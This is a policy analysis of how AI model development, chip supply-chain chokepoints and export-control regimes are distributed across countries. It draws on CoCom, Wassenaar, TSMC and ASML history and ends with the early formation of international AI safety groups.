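American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, and Chinese organisations produced 30, twice as many as the year before, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in The Next Web (2026). *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* (Data Party THU) lists 31 models for China, five for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom.

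A different sample reverses the order of the top two countries. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's study of concentration in the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) used Epoch AI data on 164 frontier models from 2025, of which 79 were Chinese and 68 American. Such counts give a minor release the same weight as a company's best model, so they are better evidence of how many developers a country has than of which country leads.

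China's standing also depends on whether use or income is measured. In July 2026, Chinese models with openly published weights handled about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. But OpenRouter is only one platform, and Epoch found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. California alone received $218 billion. The comparison understates Chinese spending because the Chinese government also invests through "guidance funds", as CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* notes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts American public spending on AI contracts and grants at $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same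 years, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom.

### The chip chain

Most of the shares below come from Akimitsu, who collected them from industry trackers and official statistics in July 2026.

| Step | Leading firm or firms | Home | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | United States | 86% |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States; Germany for Siemens | 74% for the three |
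| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| All chip-making equipment | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA | Netherlands, United States, Japan | 70% for the five |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and four others | Japan for Shin-Etsu | 90% for the five |
| Leading-edge logic chips | TSMC | Taiwan | 92% made in Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | 57% |
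| Gallium | Several producers | China | 99% |
| Rare-earth processing | Several producers | China | 90% |

The 92% figure for Taiwan comes from a 2021 source and may be too high now that TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. But Stanford HAI's report supports the general picture, finding that almost all the computing power behind notable models comes from chips made by one Taiwanese foundry.

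Nvidia's share may also be lower than the table suggests if chips that cloud companies design for their own use are counted. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's own chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Counting such chips would not change the comparison between countries much, because most of the leading designers are American. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* tracks five designers that account for most of the world's AI computing power, and only Huawei is not American. Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

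Japan's position is spread across many products. Akimitsu gives no national figure for materials, but according to an anonymous web page, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, Japanese firms account for 55% of silicon wafers and 70% of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. These figures are plausible but unsourced.

China's share of rare earths depends on the stage of the supply chain. Ruberry (2026) writes in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. According to Akimitsu, China mines 69% of the world's rare earths and holds 52% of the reserves, so the 90% figure seems to apply only to processing.

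### Measuring concentration by country

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one participant's share in percent. The index is 10,000 when one participant has a 100% share, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same index.

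The United States has 72% of computing power and China has 10%, which together contribute 72² + 10² = 5,284 to the index. The other 18% adds almost nothing if many countries share it, and 18² = 324 if a single country has it all. The index is therefore between 5,284 and 5,608, slightly above the 5,000 it would be if two countries each had half.

For high-bandwidth memory, Akimitsu gives an index of 4,174 by firm. SK Hynix's 57% share contributes 57² = 3,249. The remaining 925 implies that one of the other two firms, Samsung and Micron, has about 22% and the other about 21%. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so South Korea has 78% or 79% and the United States has the rest. By country, the index is about 6,600.

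A competition authority has reason to count firms. To find out who can refuse a licence, it is better to count countries, and that often gives a very different answer:

| Step | Index by firm | Index by country |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model developers, 2025 | about 490 | at least 4,040 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | at least 3,970 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | about 6,600 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
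| AI chip design | – | above 9,200 |
| EUV lithography | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The company figures are Akimitsu's, and the country figures follow from the shares above. The three largest cloud infrastructure companies are all American and together have 63% of the market. The chip design figure covers only the five designers Epoch tracks, so it leaves out smaller Chinese ones.

The result also depends on how broadly one defines the market. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* reports 2024 exports of integrated circuits of every kind. The top three exporters had shares of 23.9%, 17.6% and 17.2%, the largest belonging to "Other Asia, nes", a label that includes Taiwan. Together they add only about 1,180 to the index, so hardly anyone could control this market. But AI developers can't use chips made for washing machines, so the narrower markets are the relevant ones.

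### Why suppliers stay few

Fixed costs are the simplest reason. Suppose a new lithography machine costs €10 billion to develop and customers will buy 5,000 of them over its lifetime. A single maker must recover €2 million of that cost on each machine. If two makers each develop one and split the market evenly, each must recover €4 million per machine, and the later one must also persuade customers to switch. Few investors would pay to develop a second machine on those terms.

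Learning by doing adds to the advantage of existing producers. A foundry finds the causes of defects by making many chips, and its share of good chips rises as it fixes those causes. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 to process and has room for 60 chips. A foundry pays about $417 per good chip if 80% of its chips are good, while a newcomer with only 50% good chips pays about $667. The newcomer has trouble winning the orders it needs to improve.

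Customers also come to depend on one supplier's tools. A foundry adjusts hundreds of production steps to suit particular machines, and changing one machine can mean retesting many of those steps. Chip designers follow a particular foundry's rules, and moving a design to another foundry can mean redoing much of the design work. Many AI developers have written software for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt it to use another company's. A rival's product therefore has to be better or cheaper by enough to justify switching.

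The same forces affect minerals, though geology matters less than one might expect. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Gallium occurs in bauxite, the ore that is refined into alumina to make aluminium. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Akimitsu argues that a new refinery needs both ore and committed buyers, and that no company will build one if the dominant producer can undercut it.

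Other countries could therefore reduce China's control over minerals. Existing bauxite and zinc streams could yield about five times current gallium production if refiners installed the equipment to extract it. New mines take longer, often a decade or more from discovery to first production. A government that controls a mineral can expect to keep that power for years, but using it gives other countries a reason to pay for alternatives.

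The main danger for buyers is losing access to an input, rather than paying more for it. A price rise adds to the cost of a product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add only about 0.1%, but losing the gallium altogether could stop production. An export licence is therefore a stronger threat than an export tax in this industry.

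### How a hub gives a state power

In their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence", the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can turn a position like this into power over others. Global networks for money, information and goods tend to develop a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect information about everyone who uses the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

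The argument holds only if the state has domestic institutions that can make the hub's owners obey, a condition people often leave out. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps 137 parts of the AI supply chain across 47 countries and territories, and shows that the country where a company is based is often not the one where its parts are produced. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine of those parts, but only one is produced there. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four are produced in Vietnam. Neither hosting a company's headquarters nor hosting production gives a government control by itself.

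Both effects appear in chip exports. When the United States requires an export licence, it can refuse to grant one, and officials learn from the application who wants the chips, where they will go and often what the buyer will do with them. Even a government that approves nearly every sale learns a great deal about other countries' computing power.

The chip supply chain differs from the banking and internet networks that Farrell and Newman studied because each step depends on several others. ASML needs German lenses and American parts, and TSMC needs ASML's machines, American design software and Japanese materials. A government that controls one step can still have its own companies cut off at another. The United States does not hold 100% of any step in the table, but it has an advantage because its companies are strong in design, software, equipment and cloud computing.

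Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. Studies of American export controls separately address whether the controls have changed China's share of computing power.

### Countries where economic weight and rule-writing do not match

All six governments that license the most important exports for AI have a large share of at least one step. This fits the idea that the governments with the largest shares write the rules, but it is partly true by definition, since their exports matter because of those shares. Differences among the six are better evidence of whether economic weight explains who writes the rules.

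Taiwan makes and packages most of the world's advanced AI chips, yet the United States decides which chip designers TSMC can serve without extra proof. Taiwan needs foreign machines and software to make the chips and American customers to buy them. Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (November 2026) reported that Taiwan had passed China as a supplier of goods to the United States. More trade makes Taiwan more important to the United States, but it also means Taiwan would lose more in a dispute.

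An anonymous analysis, *The Machine Behind AI*, names two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, as the only makers of certain parts for EUV machines. Germany could in theory hold up production of every EUV machine, but the parts go to another EU country, so the German government has no export licence to refuse.

Economic weight is a poorer guide to who writes safety rules than to who writes export rules. The EU has under 5% of frontier computing power but has passed the most detailed binding safety law. The United Kingdom produced one notable model in 2025, the same number as Canada, yet it organised the Bletchley summit and set up one of the first government institutes for testing frontier models. South Korea produced five notable models and most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but its safety law has had less influence abroad than the EU's law or the UK's summit and institute.

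The Gulf states are gaining computing power but not much control over it. Some published figures for their computing power are far too high. *United States Anchors the Field* (2025), a blog post about a data-centre company's ranking, gives the United Arab Emirates more than 23 million H100-equivalents and Saudi Arabia 7.2 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at about 20 million in May 2026, so the ranking must include unbuilt data centres.

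The number of advanced AI chips the Gulf states can buy depends on American licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. If each chip is worth about 2.3 H100s, based on the ratio of the B200's total processing performance to the H100's, each approval covers up to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the world's stock. Both governments can afford many more chips than these approvals allow.

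### Other explanations

Market size, legal capacity, expertise and alliances each explain some of these exceptions. There are too few governments to separate the four statistically, so one can only check which cases each explanation fits.

Market size explains the EU's influence well. Foreign developers accept the AI Act because they want European customers, which is how the Brussels effect is supposed to work. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, think the AI Act is already having an effect like that of the EU's data protection law, though Chatham House disagrees. California can use a different kind of market power, because many leading developers have their headquarters there and would find it costly to leave. It also received more than three-quarters of American private AI investment in 2025. But market size can't explain the United Kingdom's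 influence, and India has a huge number of potential users but no comparable frontier safety law.

Legal capacity means having laws that cover the companies concerned and officials who can apply them. It is probably the main difference between the United States and Taiwan on exports, since American licences cover goods made abroad and Taiwan's do not. On safety, Camelli and de Mooij note that many states have no means of testing AI models. Governments may also overlook the power they have. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents and found that a third of the supply chain's parts appeared in none of them.

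Expertise helps to explain why the United Kingdom's testing institute has influence without a law behind it. But the expertise has to be inside the government. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per person, according to Stanford HAI, and neither writes many of the rules that other countries follow.

Alliances explain why countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain seldom use that position against the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military support, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. But alliances don't fully explain the terms each country gets. South Korea is a treaty ally and did not get the exemption for chip-making equipment that Japan got.

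Okolo and Raji argue that economic power and power over AI governance reinforce each other, because countries with more resources shape the rules, which then protect their lead. The chip rules fit this account. The United States used its position to restrict Chinese access to chips, and the US share of new computing power has risen. The rules may not have caused that rise, since American companies were also spending far more than anyone else. The EU fits the argument less well, because its large role in safety rules has not brought it a large share of computing power.

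## Historical records of how the export-control group was formed

The six governments that license the most important exports for AI never founded a group together. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan belonged to a Cold War committee that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. South Korea and Taiwan were not members, and China was one of the committee's targets. The United States also developed much of its present legal authority over foreign companies during the Cold War. The control points, such as Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese foundries, resulted mostly from industrial decisions that had little to do with export controls.

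### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950 and met in Paris. American, British and French officials had planned it since 1948. *Export Controls—International Coordination*, Casey's 2023 study for the US Congress, describes how the British and French governments led the talks with other Europeans. American officials preferred this because they thought a British lead was more likely to succeed. Alarm at Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb also motivated Britain and France.

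| Joined | Members |
|---|---|
| January 1950 | United States, United Kingdom, France, Italy, Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg |
| Early 1950 | Norway, Denmark, Canada, West Germany |
| 1952 | Portugal |
| 1953 | Japan, Greece, Turkey |
| 1985 | Spain |
| 1989 | Australia |

CoCom had no treaty and probably no written founding agreement. Each government put the agreed restrictions into its own law. Members kept CoCom's existence secret until 1953, when the US government disclosed it to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were not cooperating. CoCom never published its control lists, so historians have had to reconstruct them by comparing national lists.

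The fullest contemporary account is the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for Congress. It describes CoCom's three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. They agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these goods to communist countries unless every member consented to an exception.

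If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to a Soviet ministry in 1977, the French government would take the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. The other governments had 18 days to respond, though the United States often took much longer. A single objection could block the sale. If the computer contained American technology, the company might also need a separate licence from the US Commerce Department.

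On paper this gave Luxembourg the same veto as the United States. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures for 1974 to 1977 show how differently it worked in practice:

| | Requests | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States | 2,241 | 0 |
| From all other members | 3,081 | 101 |

In 1977 the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom rejected, though it also asked for more exceptions than any other member. Still, CoCom rejected only 3% of the other members' requests, and some governments avoided the procedure altogether. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it dealt with the other governments directly. A country could also declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead despite an objection, which happened about 12 times in 30 years.

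The allies had more influence over the length of the embargo list. It grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958 as tensions eased and the Europeans pressed for more trade. It had 149 items in 1976. These counts are rough, since one entry could cover a single machine or a whole class of them.

### Aid and re-export licences

The Office of Technology Assessment attributes CoCom's creation to the enormous economic leverage that the United States had over its allies after the Second World War. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was about $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's $1.8 billion of trade with Eastern Europe. Under the Battle Act of 1951, any country that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and trade with Eastern Europe had risen to about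 $2.5 billion.

The United States never cut off aid under the Battle Act. The president could waive the penalty, and an exception from CoCom gave him grounds to do so. This makes it hard to tell how much the threat achieved. An American agency insisted in 1953 that the allies had acted voluntarily, but it was then defending the policy to Congress. The allies' views after the aid ended are better evidence. In the late 1970s, West German officials still considered CoCom necessary, and even French officials, who criticised it heavily, accepted controls on weapons. One reason, according to Casey, who draws on Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), is that CoCom assured each government that its neighbours were not secretly making the sales it had given up. American aid probably explains the breadth of the early embargo better than it explains why the allies stayed for four decades.

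Re-export licences gave the United States a more lasting source of power. A French company that had bought American goods or technology needed Washington's permission to re-export them. French officials complained that the United States could delay French exports while American companies competed for the same orders. West German officials found the decisions unpredictable. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

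The foreign direct product rule also dates from this period. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), which compares CoCom with today's controls on China, traces the rule to 1959.

The allies could resist American export controls when they acted together. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline by extending American controls to the foreign subsidiaries of US firms and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. This went beyond what CoCom had agreed, and several large allies had orders at stake. The British and French governments ordered companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the measures that November.

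### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machines for making submarine propellers. The Soviet navy wanted smoother propellers, which make less noise, so that Western sensors could not track its submarines. In April 1981 a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB arranged to buy four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* records that the machines cost $17.4 million, were two storeys high and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls.

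CoCom's rules banned the sale, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model for civilian use. The company had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but according to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Toshiba's lawyers later found that Toshiba Machine had acted knowingly and that executives "at the highest level" of the company had approved the sales.

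Norway admitted the violation in early 1987. Japan did so by July, after "several months of foot-dragging", according to a participant's account in the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*. Both houses of Congress then voted for trade sanctions, and Japan's trade minister made an emergency trip to Washington to try to prevent them. The Los Angeles Times (1987) described one proposal to ban Toshiba's televisions, computers and other electronics from the United States for two to five years.

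Japan's penalties were light. A court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, and the government barred the company from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year. Japan also toughened its export law and doubled the number of investigators. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reports that the Japanese government argued that it, not Congress, was responsible for stopping sensitive exports from Japan. Congress still imposed penalties through a trade law of August 1988, which banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred their parent companies from US government contracts.

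CoCom itself had no power to punish anyone, so enforcement depended on access to the American market. Enforcement was also selective. Norwegian police found that over ten years, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Those firms faced nothing like the campaign against Toshiba. The anger about submarines was real, but the United States and Japan were also in a trade dispute over chips, which probably made Toshiba an easier target.

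### From CoCom to Wassenaar

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, most allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to trade with Russia and its neighbours. Mastanduno predicted in 1992 that CoCom would not last long without a direct military threat, and it closed on 31 March 1994.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where its founders met, began work in 1996. Its 33 founding states included Russia, and it now has 42 members. They keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which they can change only by consensus. The arrangement does not name any target countries.

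Wassenaar members decide for themselves what to export. They can't block one another's sales, as CoCom members could, and can only expect other governments to consult them before approving a sale they have refused. EUV machines are on Wassenaar's list, for example, but the arrangement doesn't oblige the Netherlands to keep them from China. Casey thinks Wassenaar succeeded CoCom only in the sense that it came later, although people often call it CoCom's successor. He groups it with the three bodies that coordinate controls on nuclear, chemical and missile technology, which also aim for broad membership.

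Wassenaar kept CoCom's rule that all members must agree to changes to the control list, but dropped the requirement that they all approve individual sales, so it cannot stop a member's export. Any single member can still keep a new technology off the list, as Russia has increasingly done since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

China applied to join in the 2000s, but members had doubts about its record on weapons technology. The application stalled, and China never joined. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) says that China sees the arrangement as hostile and humiliating, and that the arrangement helped drive China's pursuit of self-reliance in defence technology.

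### Why governments moved to smaller groups

Within a few years of Wassenaar's founding, and long before Russia's vetoes, US congressional committees were complaining that members could undercut one another. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and 37 other countries coordinated outside Wassenaar to adopt similar export controls on Russia and Belarus, mostly within weeks. In *COCOM's daughter?*, Wolf and Weinstein argued that these controls had "broken" the mould by targeting particular countries for strategic reasons, and that a new regime should build on them.

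Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* (2022) reports a proposal for a looser arrangement from a former US National Security Council official. She thought the United States should work with a different small group for each technology, made up of the countries that can produce it. For chip-making equipment, that mainly means the Netherlands and Japan. Such a group is quicker to convene, and no member can veto decisions on Russia's behalf. But it excludes governments that might later become suppliers and gives countries that buy the technology no say.

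WorldECR (2024) reported that the United States and its allies were examining another proposal, a "Wassenaar minus one" that would keep the arrangement but leave Russia out. No such body has replaced the original. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, takes this as evidence that Wassenaar still has some use, though it may also mean that governments found it easier to act nationally.

### Wassenaar in 2025 and 2026

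At their meeting in December 2025, Wassenaar's members updated the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among other things. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights, which they no longer considered militarily significant. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new control on chips or chip-making tools.

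Members still discuss such controls and work on their technical definitions in Wassenaar, then adopt them elsewhere if the group cannot. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that Russia's veto has led the EU and a growing number of states to adopt controls that members had proposed in Wassenaar but could not agree on. In September 2026 the European Commission added equipment for inspecting EUV masks, single-wafer cleaning tools and some advanced computing chips to the EU's control list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update combines Wassenaar's formal decisions of 2025 with other commitments that EU states had accepted there.

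American interest has declined, and in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. Membership is stuck too. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a document in which the Montenegrin government accuses Russia of blocking new members for some time. The next plenary, which marks the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, is due in Vienna in December 2026, chaired by South Korea.

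### How Japan and South Korea got their positions

While CoCom was restricting sales to the Soviet Union, governments and companies were deciding where chips and chip-making tools would be made. Japan's position owes a great deal to planning. From 1976 to 1980 the government and five large electronics companies ran a joint research programme on advanced chips, which also helped Japanese toolmakers. Nikon and Canon entered the market for lithography machines and overtook the American leaders during the 1980s. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory.

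American chip companies accused Japanese chipmakers of dumping, or selling below cost. In an agreement signed in September 1986, Japan agreed not to dump chips and to open its own market. A side letter included an expectation that foreign companies would have 20% of Japanese chip sales within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan judged that Japan was not complying and put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

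The agreement raised memory prices, which helped producers it did not cover. One was Samsung of South Korea, which had entered the DRAM market a few years earlier with a design licensed from the American company Micron and was the world's largest DRAM maker by the early 1990s. Samsung also gained because it kept building factories through downturns, while Japanese companies cut investment after Japan's asset bubble burst. US officials had not set out to move memory production to South Korea, whose companies now dominate high-bandwidth memory.

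Japanese chipmakers lost market share through the 1990s, but many of their suppliers kept theirs by selling to the South Korean and Taiwanese factories that replaced Japan's. As a result, Japan's control points today are mainly tools and materials rather than finished chips.

### TSMC

Taiwan's government founded TSMC in February 1987 as part of its industrial policy. A state research institute had licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976, and in 1985 officials recruited Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, to run the institute. Chang proposed a company that would make only chips designed by other companies, so customers would not have to fear it as a competitor. The government put up about 48% of the capital. Philips of the Netherlands took about 28% and contributed technology, and Taiwanese investors supplied the rest, some under pressure from officials.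 Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest.

The government planned to give Taiwan a place in the chip industry. Taiwan's rise to making most of the world's advanced chips depended on later events outside the government's control. Companies that designed chips without owning a factory were rare in 1987, and Nvidia was not founded until 1993. TSMC's competitors also dropped out as each generation of factory became more expensive. GlobalFoundries, a large American-based foundry owned by Abu Dhabi, abandoned its most advanced process in 2018, and Intel was then years late with its own.

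### EUV and ASML

Philips also formed ASML in 1984 as a joint venture with the Dutch company ASM International. ASML was at first a minor competitor to Nikon and Canon, and it survived partly through luck. *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller's history of the industry, recounts how a fire at TSMC in the late 1980s led the foundry to order more ASML machines with the insurance money.

Researchers in Japan and the United States began working on EUV lithography in the 1980s. Much of the American work took place in national laboratories at government expense. As federal funding was ending in the mid-1990s, Intel organised a consortium of chipmakers to continue the research. From 1997 the consortium paid the Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia laboratories about $250 million over several years. Because the companies were building on public research in public laboratories, the US Department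 of Energy still had a say in which foreign firms could take part.

Intel needed a manufacturer to turn the research into a product, and the strongest candidates were foreign. Nikon wanted to join, but American officials and legislators did not want to give the technology to Japan, which they regarded as the main threat to the American chip industry. ASML was allowed to join in 1999 after promising to set up research and manufacturing in the United States and buy a share of its parts there.

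ASML then bought several American companies:

| Year | Company | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Silicon Valley Group | The last major American maker of lithography machines |
| 2007 | Brion | Software that corrects distortions in printed patterns |
| 2013 | Cymer | Light sources, including those for EUV |

The US government reviewed ASML's purchase of Silicon Valley Group on security grounds and approved it after ASML agreed to seek a buyer for a subsidiary that made precision optics. The deal left the United States without a large lithography company of its own.

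Nikon and Canon pursued EUV separately and eventually gave up. The technology proved far harder than its backers expected, and chipmakers did not use it in volume production until about 2019. Intel, TSMC and Samsung had to help pay for it by investing in ASML in 2012.

### What governments planned and what they did not

| Decision | Intended result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| US–Japan agreement, 1986 | Stop dumping and open Japan's market | Helped South Korean memory makers |
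| Founding of TSMC, 1987 | Give Taiwan a chip industry | Most advanced chips come from Taiwan |
| Admission of ASML to EUV research, 1999 | Get a working machine without helping Japan | The only maker of EUV machines is Dutch |
| ASML's American purchases, 2001–2013 | Secure technology and suppliers | American technology inside Dutch machines |

The governments planned more than the word "accident" suggests. Each had an industrial aim, and the United States deliberately excluded Nikon to control who got a technology. But the exclusion was aimed at Japan, an ally, and the conditions placed on ASML concerned American jobs, research and suppliers, with no American veto over where ASML could sell. American leverage over ASML now comes mostly from general export law.

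If American officials in the 1990s had planned to keep advanced chips from China, they would probably have kept the machine in an American company. The other control points ended up in friendly countries partly by luck and partly because the United States shared technology and markets with its security partners more readily than it would have with rivals.

### Is today's group CoCom's heir?

Lind and Mastanduno find the two efforts "strikingly similar" because in both, the United States tries to keep a military lead over a rival and needs its allies' help. They expect today's controls to be harder to maintain. The two efforts are more alike in their aims and legal tools than in their membership or organisation.

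| | CoCom | Wassenaar | Today's controls on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at most | 42, including Russia | No formal membership; six governments license the main exports |
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | None named | Mainly China, for the American rules |
| Legal form | Informal agreement, national laws | Informal arrangement, national laws | National laws and bilateral deals |
| Shared list | Yes | Yes | No separate one |
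| Veto over another member's sale | Yes | No | No shared one; US law reaches many foreign sales |

Control of a scarce technology predicts which governments are in today's group much better than former membership of CoCom does. Only three of the six licensing governments belonged to CoCom. Britain and France helped found it, but neither controls a major step in making AI chips, and neither is near the centre of today's group. Taiwan is near the centre, though it was not a CoCom member.

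The target is also now China rather than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union traded little with the West. Its intelligence services stole a great deal of Western technology, but it had trouble using what it obtained. The US Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. China is a major customer of the companies whose sales the controls restrict, and its firms are much better at developing the technology they acquire. Allied governments therefore give up more revenue than they did under CoCom, to counter a threat that most of them consider less direct.

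Lind and Mastanduno warn that controls that start narrow tend to expand. American controls on China have expanded, but CoCom's record is mixed, since its list shrank by more than half between 1952 and 1958. The allies had a forum in which to press for those cuts, but they have no comparable forum for today's American list.

Neither CoCom nor today's group rests on a treaty, but CoCom let allies block some American exports, which they can no longer do. An American company needed the Dutch government's consent to sell a listed computer to Moscow, even if the Dutch seldom or never refused. Allies had no vote when the United States eased its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026.

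The American legal tools are the clearest carry-over from the CoCom years. Re-export licences and the foreign direct product rule both date from that period and outlasted the committee. The main export statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the system running under emergency powers until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. By then the United States had kept its Cold War powers over foreign companies for 24 years without the committee where its allies could object.

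## Records and first-hand accounts of how the safety group was formed

Most of the governments that took the lead on AI safety had worked together on AI policy for years. All ten members of the network of AI safety institutes, formed in 2024, except Kenya were also founding members of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Britain turned the group's attention to safety in 2023, and much of the wording in two of the group's later documents came from American texts.

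### The clubs that came first

The OECD produced the first AI principles agreed between governments. It gathered more than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities and trade unions in 2018, and its member countries adopted the principles in May 2019. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, records that the UK belonged to the working groups that developed the principles.

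France and Canada proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2018. It began work in June 2020 with 15 founding members, who pledged to respect the OECD's principles. The United States was the last G7 country to join. The first Trump administration had worried that the partnership would favour regulation, but joined partly because it wanted democracies to set standards before China did.

The table shows how far the same governments reappear later, both among those whose leaders signed a declaration at the Seoul summit and in the institutes' network.

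| Governments | Global Partnership, 2020 | Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Institutes' network, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Germany, Italy | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| India, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia | ✓ | – | – |
| Kenya | – | – | ✓ |

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They observe that the governments that moved early on AI rules are mostly those with many AI researchers, leading developers and a lot of investment. This fits most of the countries in the table but, like the UN's count, does not explain China's absence. They also expect the closest cooperation among economic and security allies, which better explains that absence.

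The G7 took up generative AI in May 2023 at its summit in Hiroshima, under Japan's presidency. The resulting talks, the Hiroshima AI Process, produced a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers that October. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, later said the code was "built heavily upon" the promises companies had made to the White House in July.

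The texts support Buchanan's account, though he had an interest in crediting the administration he worked for. Companies made eight promises to the White House, on matters such as outside testing, cybersecurity and labelling AI-generated content. Each has a counterpart among the code's eleven actions. The G7 added risk-management policies, technical standards, and protection for personal data and intellectual property. Japan ran the process, but much of the content came from an agreement between the US government and seven American companies.

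### How Britain came to call a summit

A House of Lords committee had suggested a global AI summit in London as early as April 2018. It thought Britain could not match American or Chinese investment but could bring other countries together. The summit it proposed was about the ethical use of AI rather than catastrophic risks.

The idea came back in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. Accounts of the meeting differ. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised the executives by raising the risks and inviting them to a summit that Britain was already planning.

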